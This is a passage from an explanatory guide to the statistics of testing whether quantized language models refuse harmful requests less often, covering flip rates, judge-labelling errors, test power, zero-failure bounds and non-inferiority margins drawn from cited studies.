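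Kaya compared the effects of sampling and quantization at a temperature of 0.7. Two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. The extra disagreement was not significant for either model. Across three runs of each build, Qwen2.5-3B's labels were less stable at 4 bits, but it was unclear whether Llama-3.2-3B's were.

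Random sampling doesn't bias the shift if both models use the same settings, but it widens the interval. Repeated replies can narrow it again. The variance of the shift has two parts:

variance = (variance of true differences between prompts + sampling variance / replies per prompt) / number of prompts

In Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B data, sampling accounts for nearly all of the variance. With one reply per prompt from each model, the standard error on 562 prompts would be about 1.9 points. Ten replies per prompt might cut that to about a third, although Kaya's data are too limited to show how much variance would remain. When the true differences between prompts are large, extra replies help less and the deployer needs more prompts.

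Testing at temperature zero removes most of this noise, but it doesn't show how often a deployed model will refuse if it samples its replies. A prompt that the model would refuse 55% of the time may count as a refusal in every greedy run, while a user who is refused can ask again. Among the prompts for which Larsen saw at least one full compliance, he estimated that 69% would produce one within five attempts. These unstable prompts are therefore a safety concern for the original model as well as a source of noise in the comparison.

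### A different calibration sample

Singh tested how much the choice of calibration text matters by drawing five different sets of 128 passages from the same web crawl. Singh used each set to make two 4-bit builds of each of four models, one with GPTQ and one with AWQ.

Singh then compared the two methods on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and test, the better method depended on which sample was used. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, GPTQ's accuracy minus AWQ's was −1.6, −2.7, −4.7, +1.8 and −1.4 points across the five samples. A developer who used only the fourth sample would have concluded that GPTQ was better.

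The MMLU results are the stronger evidence because that test has 14,042 questions, which keeps the standard error from the choice of questions to about 0.4 points. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B's GPTQ builds still varied by 6.4 points from draw to draw. Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where Singh used 1,000 questions and the average gap between the methods was often too small to measure. Averages over the five draws were more stable than single draws.

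A confidence interval for one build doesn't include this variation, because the weights are fixed and the interval covers only the choice of prompts and, if the model samples, the choice of tokens. That is enough for a deployer who tests the exact file it will use. But a published result for "Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ" may not apply to another GPTQ build of the same model, and a deployer who repeats the quantization with new calibration text has a new build to test. Singh measured accuracy, so the size of the effect on refusals is unknown. It could be larger, since Kaya's artificial errors of equal size had very different effects on compliance.

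### Scoring the same replies differently

The largest change in results in Singh's study came from the scoring method, with the model and its output unchanged. To score a mathematics problem, a program has to find the final answer in the reply. The standard GSM8K software includes a strict rule and a flexible one for doing this, and the strict rule rejected answers with a dollar sign before the number. It rejected 617 of 1,000 replies from the 16-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B, but another scoring program counted 336 of those as correct. Measured accuracy was 0.232 with the strict rule and 0.566 with a more lenient one.

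If an evaluator scored the original with one rule and the build with the other, the difference in scores would be much larger than any plausible effect of 4-bit rounding. Using the strict rule for both models would not fully solve the problem, because a build that wrote more dollar signs than its original would seem worse at mathematics even if its answers were equally good.

Changing the prompt format can flip about as many results as quantization. On 200 of the problems, turning off the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user, flipped 32.0% of the original model's results. Quantizing the same model to 4 bits flipped 28.7% on average across ten builds. These results cover one small model, but they show why both models need identical prompts and scoring.

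Changing the judge can also move a refusal rate. Larsen had two language models label the same 35,005 replies. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 87.0% of them as refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 80.4%. A deployer who took the original model's refusal rate from a published study and used a different judge to score the quantized build could therefore see a 6.6-point difference even if the replies were identical.

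A judge model can give different labels to identical text. Larsen found 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B had given the same reply five times, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, gave mixed labels on 9 of them. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the labels were mixed on only 1 of 643 such prompts, so the noise in a judge's labels depends on which model's replies it is labeling.

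### How label errors change a shift

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful replies that it labels harmful, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the effect on a measured rate:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

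If both values are the same for the two models, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives:

measured shift = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true shift

The judge's errors shrink the measured shift if they are equally common on both models' replies, but they can create or hide a shift if they are more common on one model's replies. In the example below, 10% of the original model's replies are harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% on the original's replies, so the measured harmful rate is 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%.

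| Judge's errors on the build's replies | Build's true rate | Build's measured rate | True shift | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for the original | 16% | 17.0% | +6.0 | +4.5 |
| More false alarms (specificity 92%) | 10% | 15.2% | 0 | +2.7 |
| More misses (sensitivity 55%) | 16% | 13.0% | +6.0 | +0.5 |

The judge could raise more false alarms on the quantized model if quantization makes some replies incoherent and the judge counts them as compliance. It could also miss more harmful replies if the quantized model surrounds harmful content with more warnings than the original does. Collecting more prompts would narrow the interval around the estimated shift but wouldn't correct the bias from either error.

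False alarms matter most when harmful replies are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. If 1% of replies were harmful, this judge would flag about 5.8% of replies, and roughly 5 of those percentage points would be false alarms. If the judge's specificity were then one point lower on the build's replies, the build's measured rate would rise by about one point, which is as much as the true rate.

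Random errors also widen the interval. For judges that give graded scores, Singh proposes a simple formula, in which ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on the two replies to a prompt:

variance of the measured difference = variance of the true difference + 2 × variance of the judge's errors × (1 − ρ)

If the judge misunderstands a prompt and overrates both replies by the same amount, the difference between their scores doesn't change, but unrelated errors on the two replies add their full variance to that difference.

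With a sample of replies that people have labelled, a deployer can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and solve the first formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first row of the example, this gives (0.170 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.16, the correct rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a matching confidence interval. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. The deployer therefore needs human labels for replies from both the original and the build. Correcting both with error rates estimated on the original alone would enlarge the false shift in the second row from 2.7 to 3.6 points.

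Asking the judge several times and taking the majority label removes some random noise, but it doesn't correct consistent mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that a majority vote recovers the true label only if the judge is usually right both about items it should accept and about items it should reject. In one of the paper's tests, the smallest model accepted 78.6% of the items it should have rejected.

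### When the judge and a human disagree

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B with the start of each reply already written. The 4-bit build's shift was +19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4) using human labels, about three times the +6.2 points using the judge's labels.

Much of the disagreement came from cutting replies off at 128 tokens. About 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached that limit, and many started with something like a refusal, began to comply and were then cut off. The judge tended to require harmful content in the text itself, while the human labelers also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. The two disagreed on 27.9% of the truncated replies and 12.9% of the complete ones. Overall, the judge rated 21.1% of replies harmful, and the human labelers rated 38.3% harmful.

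Kaya's figures imply that the judge caught about half of the replies that humans labeled harmful and flagged few harmless ones. If those error rates held for both models, a measured shift of 6.2 points would correspond to a true shift of roughly 13 to 15 points. The harmful replies that the judge missed could therefore explain much of the gap between the two estimates, and chance could explain the rest.

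The human estimate also has weaknesses. Kaya was the only annotator. He labelled every pair in which the judge had given the two replies different labels, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which it had labelled both harmless. Each of those 25 pairs represented about 16 prompts, so changing the label of one reply could move the estimated shift by 2.8 points. The human labels are good evidence that harmful continuations increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

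### What a null comparison can and cannot correct

A null comparison is most useful when it isolates one difference in the set-up. If the build needs different software from the original, the deployer can run the original in both programs. Kaya did this at 16 bits for two models and found differences of 2.5 and 0.8 points, neither significant. The same check could have helped explain the large drops in refusals in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, which ran in different software from the originals. If the rate differs between the two programs, the deployer can use the original's results from the build's software as the baseline, which removes the software's effect from the comparison.

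A null comparison also gives a baseline flip rate, but you can't simply subtract it. If the 8-bit flip rate is 10% and the 4-bit rate is 18%, quantization didn't necessarily cause flips on 8% of prompts, because the two builds may flip different prompts. Subtracting the 8-bit shift from the 4-bit shift makes the 8-bit build the baseline, and that build may have changed too. The null result is also uncertain. With 562 prompts and a flip rate of 9.6%, the 95% interval for the shift extends about 2.6 points either side, so the comparison could miss a software problem that shifts results by two points.

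The null comparison doesn't reveal errors that affect both models equally. A judge that misses half of all harmful replies can report almost no shift in the null comparison and still report only half of the real shift in the 4-bit build. An 8-bit build also tends to write much like the original, so the null comparison may not reveal that the judge scores a 4-bit build's broken or long-winded replies less accurately. Checking for that requires someone to read the 4-bit build's replies. The null comparison also can't show how a build made with different calibration text would behave, or whether the test prompts resemble users' future requests.

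## What does a small, non-significant change in safety behaviour show?

On its own, it shows very little, because the interval around it may include both no change and a loss that matters.

Medical researchers have often mistaken a non-significant result for evidence of no difference. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it had only 100, which gave it a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the researchers considered worthwhile. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

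Published claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original are often hard to verify. Singh audited 16 such claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks it was based on, and five gave too little information for a reader to check them numerically.

### Reading the interval

In the worked example with 1,000 harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell from 95.0% to 94.2%, with a 95% interval for the change of −2.2 to +0.6 points. If every failure to refuse produces a harmful answer, the original model gives 500 harmful answers per 10,000 such requests. Taking that figure as fixed, the quantized build could give between about 440 and 720. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a slight improvement to an increase in harmful answers of more than 40%.

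The measured fall of 0.8 points fits the data best, and other values in the interval fit less well the further they are from it. A true fall of 1.6 points fits about as well as no change, because both are 0.8 points from the estimate. A true fall of one point fits nearly twice as well as no change, so the result slightly favours a small loss of refusals, even though it is non-significant.

### How likely was the test to find a real loss?

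Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. Kübler and colleagues give an approximate formula for the one-sided paired test at the 5% level:

power = Φ(*d* × √(*N* / *f*) − 1.645)

Here *d* is the true fall as a proportion, *N* the number of prompts and *f* the flip rate. Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability using the normal curve. In the worked example, √(1,000 / 0.048) is about 144. For a one-point fall, *d* is 0.01, so the number in brackets is −0.20 and the power is 42%. The table also shows a smaller test with the same flip rate.

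| True fall in refusals | Power with 200 prompts | Power with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 9% | 18% |
| 1 point | 16% | 42% |
| 2 points | 36% | 89% |
| 3 points | 61% | over 99% |

With 1,000 prompts, the test would detect a one-point fall less than half the time, and the exact version of the test would detect it only about a third of the time.

Zhuang and colleagues rearrange the calculation to find the smallest effect that a test will reliably detect. For a two-sided test with 80% power, it is at most about 2.8 × √(*f* / *N*). With 500 questions (*N* = 500), that is 4.0 percentage points if 10% of answers flip (*f* = 0.10) and 2.8 points if 5% do. A smaller effect may still exist, and the test may detect it, but not reliably.

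Before the test, the deployer should compute its power to detect a shift that would matter. Some statistical software reports "observed power", which treats the measured shift as the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) show in *The Abuse of Power* that this figure is only the p-value in another form. A one-sided result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has an observed power of 50%, and any larger p-value gives lower observed power. The first section's tests with 200 and 20,000 prompts would have nearly the same observed power, 12% and 13%, although only the larger test ruled out a three-point fall.

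Hoenig and Heisey also object to using a test's power to detect an important effect to interpret its result afterwards. Once the results are in, the interval is more informative than the power because it depends on what the test found. The 1,000-prompt test had an 89% chance of detecting a two-point fall, but the interval extends to −2.2, so the non-significant result doesn't exclude a fall of that size. If refusals had instead risen by 0.8 points, the interval would have easily excluded a two-point fall, but the power would have been the same.

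### When the test finds no failures

A rare failure can easily be absent from a sample, so a build that refuses every prompt in a set may still have a failure rate above zero. The usual confidence interval doesn't show this uncertainty, because the standard error is zero when no failures are observed.

If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

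upper 95% limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

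If a quantized build has no failures on 300 harmful prompts, the result is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 1%. At that rate, 10,000 such requests a month would produce 100 harmful answers. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure. A single failure in 300 would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The limit on the failure rate applies only to requests like those in the test. It is also weak evidence about the effect of quantization if the original model had no failures either. The original's failure rate could be 0.01% and the quantized build's 0.9%, and both would probably have few or no failures on 300 prompts.

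### What an average can hide

Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the worked example cover 20 subjects, with 50 prompts on each. The original refuses all 50 requests about poisons, and the build refuses 43. The other 950 prompts produce 21 lost refusals and 20 gained ones. The totals are still 28 lost and 20 gained, so the overall fall is still a non-significant 0.8 points. But the build fails to refuse 14% of requests about poisons, which could matter far more than a 0.8-point fall spread evenly across subjects.

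Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of bias tests and found that up to 21% of responses could flip between biased and unbiased without changing the overall score. Whether such flips matter depends on which people and questions they affect.

Reporting each subject separately would show the loss on poisons, but small categories provide weak evidence of safety. Even if the build had refused all 50 requests, a failure rate of about 6% would still be possible by the rule of three.

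### Many outcomes at once

Separate tests for 20 subjects would also raise the chance of at least one false alarm, to as much as 64%, so researchers use stricter thresholds. In Holm's method, a common choice, they compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, here 0.0025. If it is below that threshold, they compare the next smallest with 0.05 / 19, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold.

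The seven lost refusals on poisons, with no gains, have a mid-p value of 0.004. This would be significant in a single test but isn't after Holm's correction for 20 tests. The other subjects diluted the loss in the overall test, and testing so many subjects separately requires a correction too strict for the loss to be significant.

Correcting for multiple outcomes also reduces the power of larger tests. With 1,000 prompts for each outcome and the same flip rate as before, the power to detect a two-point fall is 89% for a single outcome. At the strictest threshold, it drops to 69% for six outcomes and 53% for 20. A deployer can limit this loss by naming a few primary outcomes in advance. For the most dangerous subjects, a deployer should also read every lost refusal, whatever the corrected p-value.

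Non-significant results can also provide stronger evidence when combined. Altman and Bland cite trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only 5 of the 24 trials found a significant benefit, but all 24 combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value because most of the individual trials were non-significant.

Zhuang and colleagues' accuracy results for 4-bit models have a similar pattern. All 16 changes were below the 4.0-point limit that assumes a 10% flip rate. But accuracy fell in 13 of the comparisons, and the average change across all 16 was a drop of 0.6 points. If rises and falls were equally likely and the comparisons were independent, 13 or more would fall only about 1% of the time. The comparisons share models and questions, so the true probability is probably higher. Still, the 16 results together are better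 evidence of a small loss than any one of them, and it would be wrong to count them as 16 findings of no effect.

A deployer could do the same with several sets of harmful prompts. The deployer should decide whether to combine them before seeing any results, because someone who looks through enough results will usually find a group that all changed in the same direction.

### A null primary outcome and a secondary one that moved

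Several of these problems arose in a preregistered study of Qwen3-4B, *Does post-training quantization change welfare-relevant indicators in open-weight language models?*, which was posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. The study examined behaviour that might bear on a model's own welfare, such as expressions of distress. It didn't test refusals of harmful requests, but its results raise the same questions of interpretation.

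The experimenter compared the original model with round-to-nearest builds at 8, 4 and 3 bits. The primary outcome was how often the model used a tool to end a conversation out of refusal or aversion, over 154 scenarios with ten replies each. To preserve power, the experimenter planned to apply Holm's correction to the three comparisons on this outcome rather than to all nine in the study. Even so, the test had 80% power only for changes of at least 12.7 points. A secondary outcome was the model's frustration, which a judge scored from 0 to 10 while a simulated user repeatedly rejected the model's work. The experimenter acknowledged in the plan that this part had too little power to detect small changes.

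The 3-bit build was so degraded that the experimenter excluded it from the main analysis, as planned. In the 4-bit build, the rate of ending conversations fell by 0.4 points (p = 0.91), which implies a 95% interval of very roughly seven points either side of zero. This is good evidence against a change of ten points but not against one of five.

Although the average did not change, the usual outcome flipped in 32% of scenarios at 4 bits, compared with the 13% expected from random sampling. To check the method, the experimenter ran SmolLM3-3B through the same test, and its rate rose by a statistically significant 6.1 points at 4 bits. So the procedure could detect a shift less than half the size of the planning figure, at least in that model.

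Frustration in the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B rose by 0.9 points on the ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.0004. Low power doesn't invalidate a significant result, but it makes the estimate likely to be too large, because a small test usually reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. The experimenter treated the rise as suggestive and ran a new test with different prompts.

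Frustration rose again, by 1.4 points, but about half of the increase was associated with longer and more repetitive replies, and the rest was not significant. The test did not reproduce another secondary finding, that replies to the same prompt varied more after quantization. The primary result did not rule out a moderate change, and the secondary results justified further testing but were not yet strong enough to rely on.

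### Adding what was known before the test

A p-value takes no account of earlier evidence. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a statement of how likely different shifts were before the test, and updates it with the result. If both can be described by normal curves, the update is an average weighted by precision:

updated shift = (prior mean / prior variance + measured shift / SE²) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / SE²)

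updated variance = 1 / (1 / prior variance + 1 / SE²)

SE is the standard error of the measured shift. The earlier expectation for an ordinary 4-bit build was a one-in-four chance of a shift larger than five points in either direction. A normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4.35 points gives the same probability.

The 200-prompt test in the first section found a fall of 2.0 points, with a standard error of 2.55. Combining that result with this prior gives an updated estimate of a 1.5-point fall, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The second prior in the table is for a more suspicious deployer who has seen similar builds of the same model lose about four points. This deployer uses a standard deviation of 2.

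| Chance that refusals fell by more than 2 points | Before testing | After the 200-prompt test | After the 1,000-prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior centred on no change | 32% | 41% | 4% |
| Prior centred on a 4-point fall | 84% | 78% | 9% |

With the neutral prior, the non-significant result from 200 prompts raises the probability of a fall of more than two points. The probability of a fall of more than three points, the size that the deployer in that example cared about, stays at 25%. The test mostly ruled out large improvements. After 1,000 prompts, both deployers would consider a fall of more than two points unlikely, so their starting beliefs matter much less.

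The priors here are judgements, and a deployer could choose one that gives the answer they want. Writing the prior down before the test and repeating the calculation with a more pessimistic prior would make this kind of choice harder.

Priors matter even more when a test finds no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting results. For no failures in 300 prompts, one common prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, gives an expected rate of 0.33%, while another, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17%. The paper recommends using real prior information instead. It also advises against using the upper 95% limit in later calculations as a precaution. Here that limit is 1%, so a deployer who planned for it would expect three to six times as many harmful answers as these two priors imply.

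### Treating every fall as a loss

A small fall in refusals doesn't by itself show that quantization did damage, because the measured refusal rate would fall about half the time even if quantization had no effect. People who know that a non-significant result doesn't prove safety may overcorrect by rejecting every build whose measured safety is lower than the original's. This rule would reject about half of all unchanged builds. Testing more prompts wouldn't help, because the measured differences would shrink but still be negative about half the time. With five independent outcomes, about 97% of unchanged builds would seem to get worse on at least one. The rule would also have rejected Kaya's 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, whose 0.7-point rise in harmful compliance was well within the range expected by chance.

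Treating the worst value in an interval as the likely one is also a mistake. In the worked example, a deployer who reported that quantization raises harmful answers to 7.2% would be as selective as one who reported an improvement to 4.4%. A fair report would give the measured fall of 0.8 points and the whole interval, and say that the test can't distinguish no change from a fall of one or two points.

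When public health is at stake and the evidence is weak, Altman and Bland recommend estimating the size of the possible effect and looking for further evidence rather than doing nothing. They recommend more effort when the harm would be serious or many people are exposed. For a quantized model, this supports running a larger test of a doubtful build, especially on dangerous subjects, but a negative estimate alone doesn't show that the build has become less safe.

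## How can a deployer show that a change is small enough?

A deployer can show that a change is small enough by declaring, before testing, how large a fall in refusals it would accept, and then collecting enough data to rule out a larger one. This largest acceptable shift is called the *margin*. The tests in this section start by assuming that the change is too large, so a build usually fails if the sample is small. It would usually pass an ordinary significance test on the same sample, because that test starts by assuming that nothing has changed.

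### Two tests based on one interval

A *non-inferiority test* checks whether the build is worse than the original by less than the margin, and it ignores any improvement. An *equivalence test* checks whether the shift is within the margin in both directions, usually with two one-sided tests (TOST). The build passes only if one test rules out a fall as large as the margin and the other rules out a rise that large.

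If each one-sided test allows a 5% error, the deployer can read both results from a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side. SE is the standard error of the shift:

non-inferior if: shift − 1.645 × SE > −margin

equivalent if, in addition: shift + 1.645 × SE < margin

In the worked example with 1,000 harmful prompts, the shift was −0.8 points with a standard error of 0.69, so the 90% interval runs from about −1.9 to +0.3. The build passes both tests with a two-point margin (one-sided p = 0.04 for non-inferiority) but fails both with a one-point margin (p = 0.39), because a fall of more than one point remains plausible.

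The result only narrowly passes at the two-point margin. The exact lower limit is −1.94, and one more lost refusal would have moved it to −2.05. If the true fall were 0.8 points, repeating the test with new prompts would produce a pass only about half the time.

Drug regulators normally use a 95% interval, which lowers the chance of passing a treatment that is worse by exactly the margin from 5% to 2.5%. In the worked example, the 95% interval starts at −2.2, so the build would fail. Using a 95% interval also takes about 27% more prompts to reach the same power. Either rule is defensible, but the deployer has to choose one before seeing the result.

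A non-inferiority test is usually the right one for refusals of harmful requests, because a rise in those refusals is not a loss of safety. Over-refusal then needs a separate non-inferiority test on harmless prompts, with its own margin. An equivalence test suits a publisher who claims that a quantized build behaves the same as the original.

### Possible results

The table shows six invented results for refusals of harmful requests, judged against a two-point margin.

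| Shift in points, with 90% interval | Significant change? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (−0.9 to +0.5) | No | Yes | Yes | Any change is acceptably small |
| −1.0 (−1.6 to −0.4) | Fall | Yes | Yes | Refusals fell, but by an acceptable amount |
| −0.8 (−3.2 to +1.6) | No | No | No | Inconclusive |
| −2.2 (−3.4 to −1.0) | Fall | No | No | Refusals fell, perhaps by too much |
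| −4.0 (−5.3 to −2.7) | Fall | No | No | Refusals fell by too much |
| +2.4 (+1.2 to +3.6) | Rise | Yes | No | Refusals rose; check harmless requests |

The two results in the second row are compatible because the tests address different questions. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, includes a similar case, in which a new drug is clearly worse than the established one and still meets the standard. Kübler and colleagues' 8-bit cache build of Llama 3.1 8B is an example from quantization. Its accuracy changed by −0.79 points, with a 90% interval from about −1.1 to −0.5. The loss is almost certainly real, but the build would pass a two-point margin and narrowly fail a one-point margin.

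Kaya's Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B belongs in the third row. Its harmful compliance rose by a non-significant 2.5 points on 400 jailbreak prompts, and 11.5% of the labels flipped. The 90% interval for the rise is roughly −0.3 to +5.3 points, so the build would fail even with a five-point margin. The build may still be acceptable, but these data can't show that it is.

Inconclusive results seem to be the norm. Among the 1,707 public accuracy comparisons that Singh collected, 1,207 showed neither equivalence within two points nor a significant difference. Many of those tests had few questions. The published counts imply that 11 comparisons showed both equivalence and a significant difference.

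### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose the build is truly unchanged, *f* is the flip rate and *N* the number of prompts. The standard error is then about √(*f* / *N*). To pass the non-inferiority test with margin *m*, the measured shift has to be above −*m* + 1.645 standard errors. Chance will put it there 80% of the time if that threshold is 0.842 standard errors below zero. The margin must therefore equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, which gives:

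*N* = *f* × (2.487 / *m*)²

At the worked example's flip rate of 4.8%, a deployer needs about 740 prompts for a two-point margin (*m* = 0.02) and about 2,970 for a one-point margin. The table gives the number of prompts for other flip rates. A change of hardware alone flipped about 2.5% of answers in Kübler and colleagues' tests, and the median flip rate in Singh's public comparisons is 12%.

| Margin | 2.5% flips | 4.8% flips | 12% flips |
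|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 170 | 330 | 820 |
| 2 points | 390 | 740 | 1,850 |
| 1 point | 1,550 | 2,970 | 7,420 |
| 0.5 points | 6,180 | 11,870 | 29,680 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. Flips in both directions count towards *f*, so a build whose labels change often needs many prompts to pass, even if the changes cancel out.

Testing a build that really is slightly worse takes more prompts, because its true fall is closer to the margin. If the true fall is *d*, the formula uses *m* − *d* instead of *m*. These figures again assume a 4.8% flip rate.

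| True change in refusals | Prompts for a 2-point margin | Prompts for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.5 points | 470 | 1,320 |
| No change | 740 | 2,970 |
| Fall of 0.5 points | 1,320 | 11,870 |
| Fall of 1 point | 2,970 | No number is enough |
| Fall of 1.5 points | 11,870 | No number is enough |

A build whose true drop equals the margin passes about 5% of the time, however large the test is. A deployer who expects a small drop should therefore assume that drop, rather than zero, when choosing the size of the test.

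Failing the test is not evidence of harm. With 200 prompts and 4.8% flips, an unchanged build would pass a two-point margin only 36% of the time, so rejecting every build that failed would exclude nearly two-thirds of the harmless ones.

A build that must pass on several sets of prompts is more likely to be rejected unnecessarily. If each of six independent tests has 80% power, an unchanged build passes all six only 26% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all six to 80% takes nearly twice as many prompts in each set. The deployer doesn't need a stricter threshold for each set, because a build that is too much worse on any one of them still has at most a 5% chance of passing that set.

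The formula requires a flip rate, which the deployer won't know before running the build. A pilot on separate prompts can give a rough estimate. If 10 of 200 pilot prompts flip, the true rate could plausibly be between 2.7% and 9.0%, and planning for 9.0% with a two-point margin requires about 1,390 prompts in the main test. Changing the sample size partway through the main test is riskier. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft whose consultation closed in May 2026, warns that doing so can substantially raise the rate of false passes unless the statistical method allows for it.

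If a refusal test uses groups of related prompts, the deployer needs the clustered standard error. If clustering doubles the standard error, the test needs four times as many prompts for the same precision. The normal approximation is also unreliable when there are few flips. With no flips, the calculated interval has zero width and would fall within any margin, so the deployer should use the rule of three instead.

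### Singh's tables for equivalence

Singh used the same formula to work out how many questions an equivalence claim needs on eleven common benchmarks, taking the flip rates from the public comparisons. The sample sizes in the published tables are meant to give 80% power for two-sided equivalence, assuming no true shift, but they appear to give only about 60%.

At those sample sizes, an unchanged build has a 20% chance of failing the test for a fall and a 20% chance of failing the test for a rise. It can't fail both, so the chances add up to 40%, leaving 60% power. For 80% power, the build may fail each test only 10% of the time, so 1.282 replaces 0.842 in the formula and the number of questions grows by a factor of 1.39. Singh's appendix justifies using 1.645 for the one-sided tests but doesn't make this second adjustment. The original figures are correct for non-inferiority.

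| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Singh's number, 2-point margin | Number for 80% power, equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

GPQA is much harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because fewer of its answers flip. Without pairing, the formula would give 7,722 questions for the comparisons as a whole, about four times Singh's figure.

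None of the eleven benchmarks measures refusals, and Singh warns against applying the tables to other kinds of test. The flip rate on jailbreak prompts can be higher than on any of the eleven benchmarks, as it was for Kaya's round-to-nearest build of Llama-3.2-3B, where 16.8% of 400 labels flipped. A deployer testing refusals can still use the formula but needs to measure the flip rate on its own test.

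### Choosing a margin for safety

Statistics can't determine how much loss of safety is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency's earlier guideline on margins required both a clinical and a statistical justification and stated that no single rule could cover every clinical situation. For a language model, the equivalent of the clinical justification is an account of the consequences of the extra failures.

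One approach is to work backwards from the number of harmful answers:

margin = acceptable extra harmful answers / expected harmful requests

The figures below are invented. They assume that each lost refusal produces a harmful answer and that 4.8% of labels flip.

| Type of request | Requests per month | Acceptable extra harmful answers | Margin | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting jokes | 5,000 | 150 | 3 points | 330 |
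| Help with fraud | 2,000 | 20 | 1 point | 2,970 |
| Help with poisons | 400 | 1 | 0.25 points | 47,500 |

Fewer labels would probably flip on requests about poisons, but even if only 1% did, the test would need about 9,900 prompts. Few deployers could write that many distinct requests on one subject. For drugs, the European Medicines Agency's draft says that if a trial of feasible size can't exclude an important loss, the sponsor should acknowledge that and not define "an arbitrary achievable margin". The same reasoning applies to a dangerous subject on which a model receives few requests, so a deployer shouldn't pick a margin just because 500 prompts could meet it.

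Calculating the margin from traffic can also make it far too large when requests are rare. If a model gets only ten requests about poisons a month and the deployer accepts one extra answer, the margin is ten percentage points. People who want such answers can seek out a model that gives them, so past traffic may understate future demand. For the most serious harms, a deployer should cap the margin however low the expected traffic is.

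A margin can be absolute, such as two percentage points, or relative, such as a 20% increase in failures. If the original model fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests, a two-point fall in refusals raises failures by 40%. If it fails to refuse 0.5%, the same fall multiplies failures by five. A 20% relative margin would allow one extra point in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A relative margin guards better against a large proportional increase, but it can be impractical to test. Even with a flip rate of 0.5%, a 0.1-point margin needs about 31,000 prompts.

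The FDA notes that relative measures often vary less than absolute differences across populations with different underlying rates of the outcome. If the same is true of prompts, a relative result from a hard test set would apply better to easier everyday requests than an absolute one. Nobody appears to have tested this for quantized models. The number of extra harmful answers still depends on the absolute change, so it makes sense to state the margin in both relative and absolute terms.

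### What drug regulators' rules can and can't offer

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the established drug's entire benefit over a placebo, so a new drug that loses less than M1 still has some effect. M2, which is smaller, is the largest loss of benefit that is clinically acceptable.

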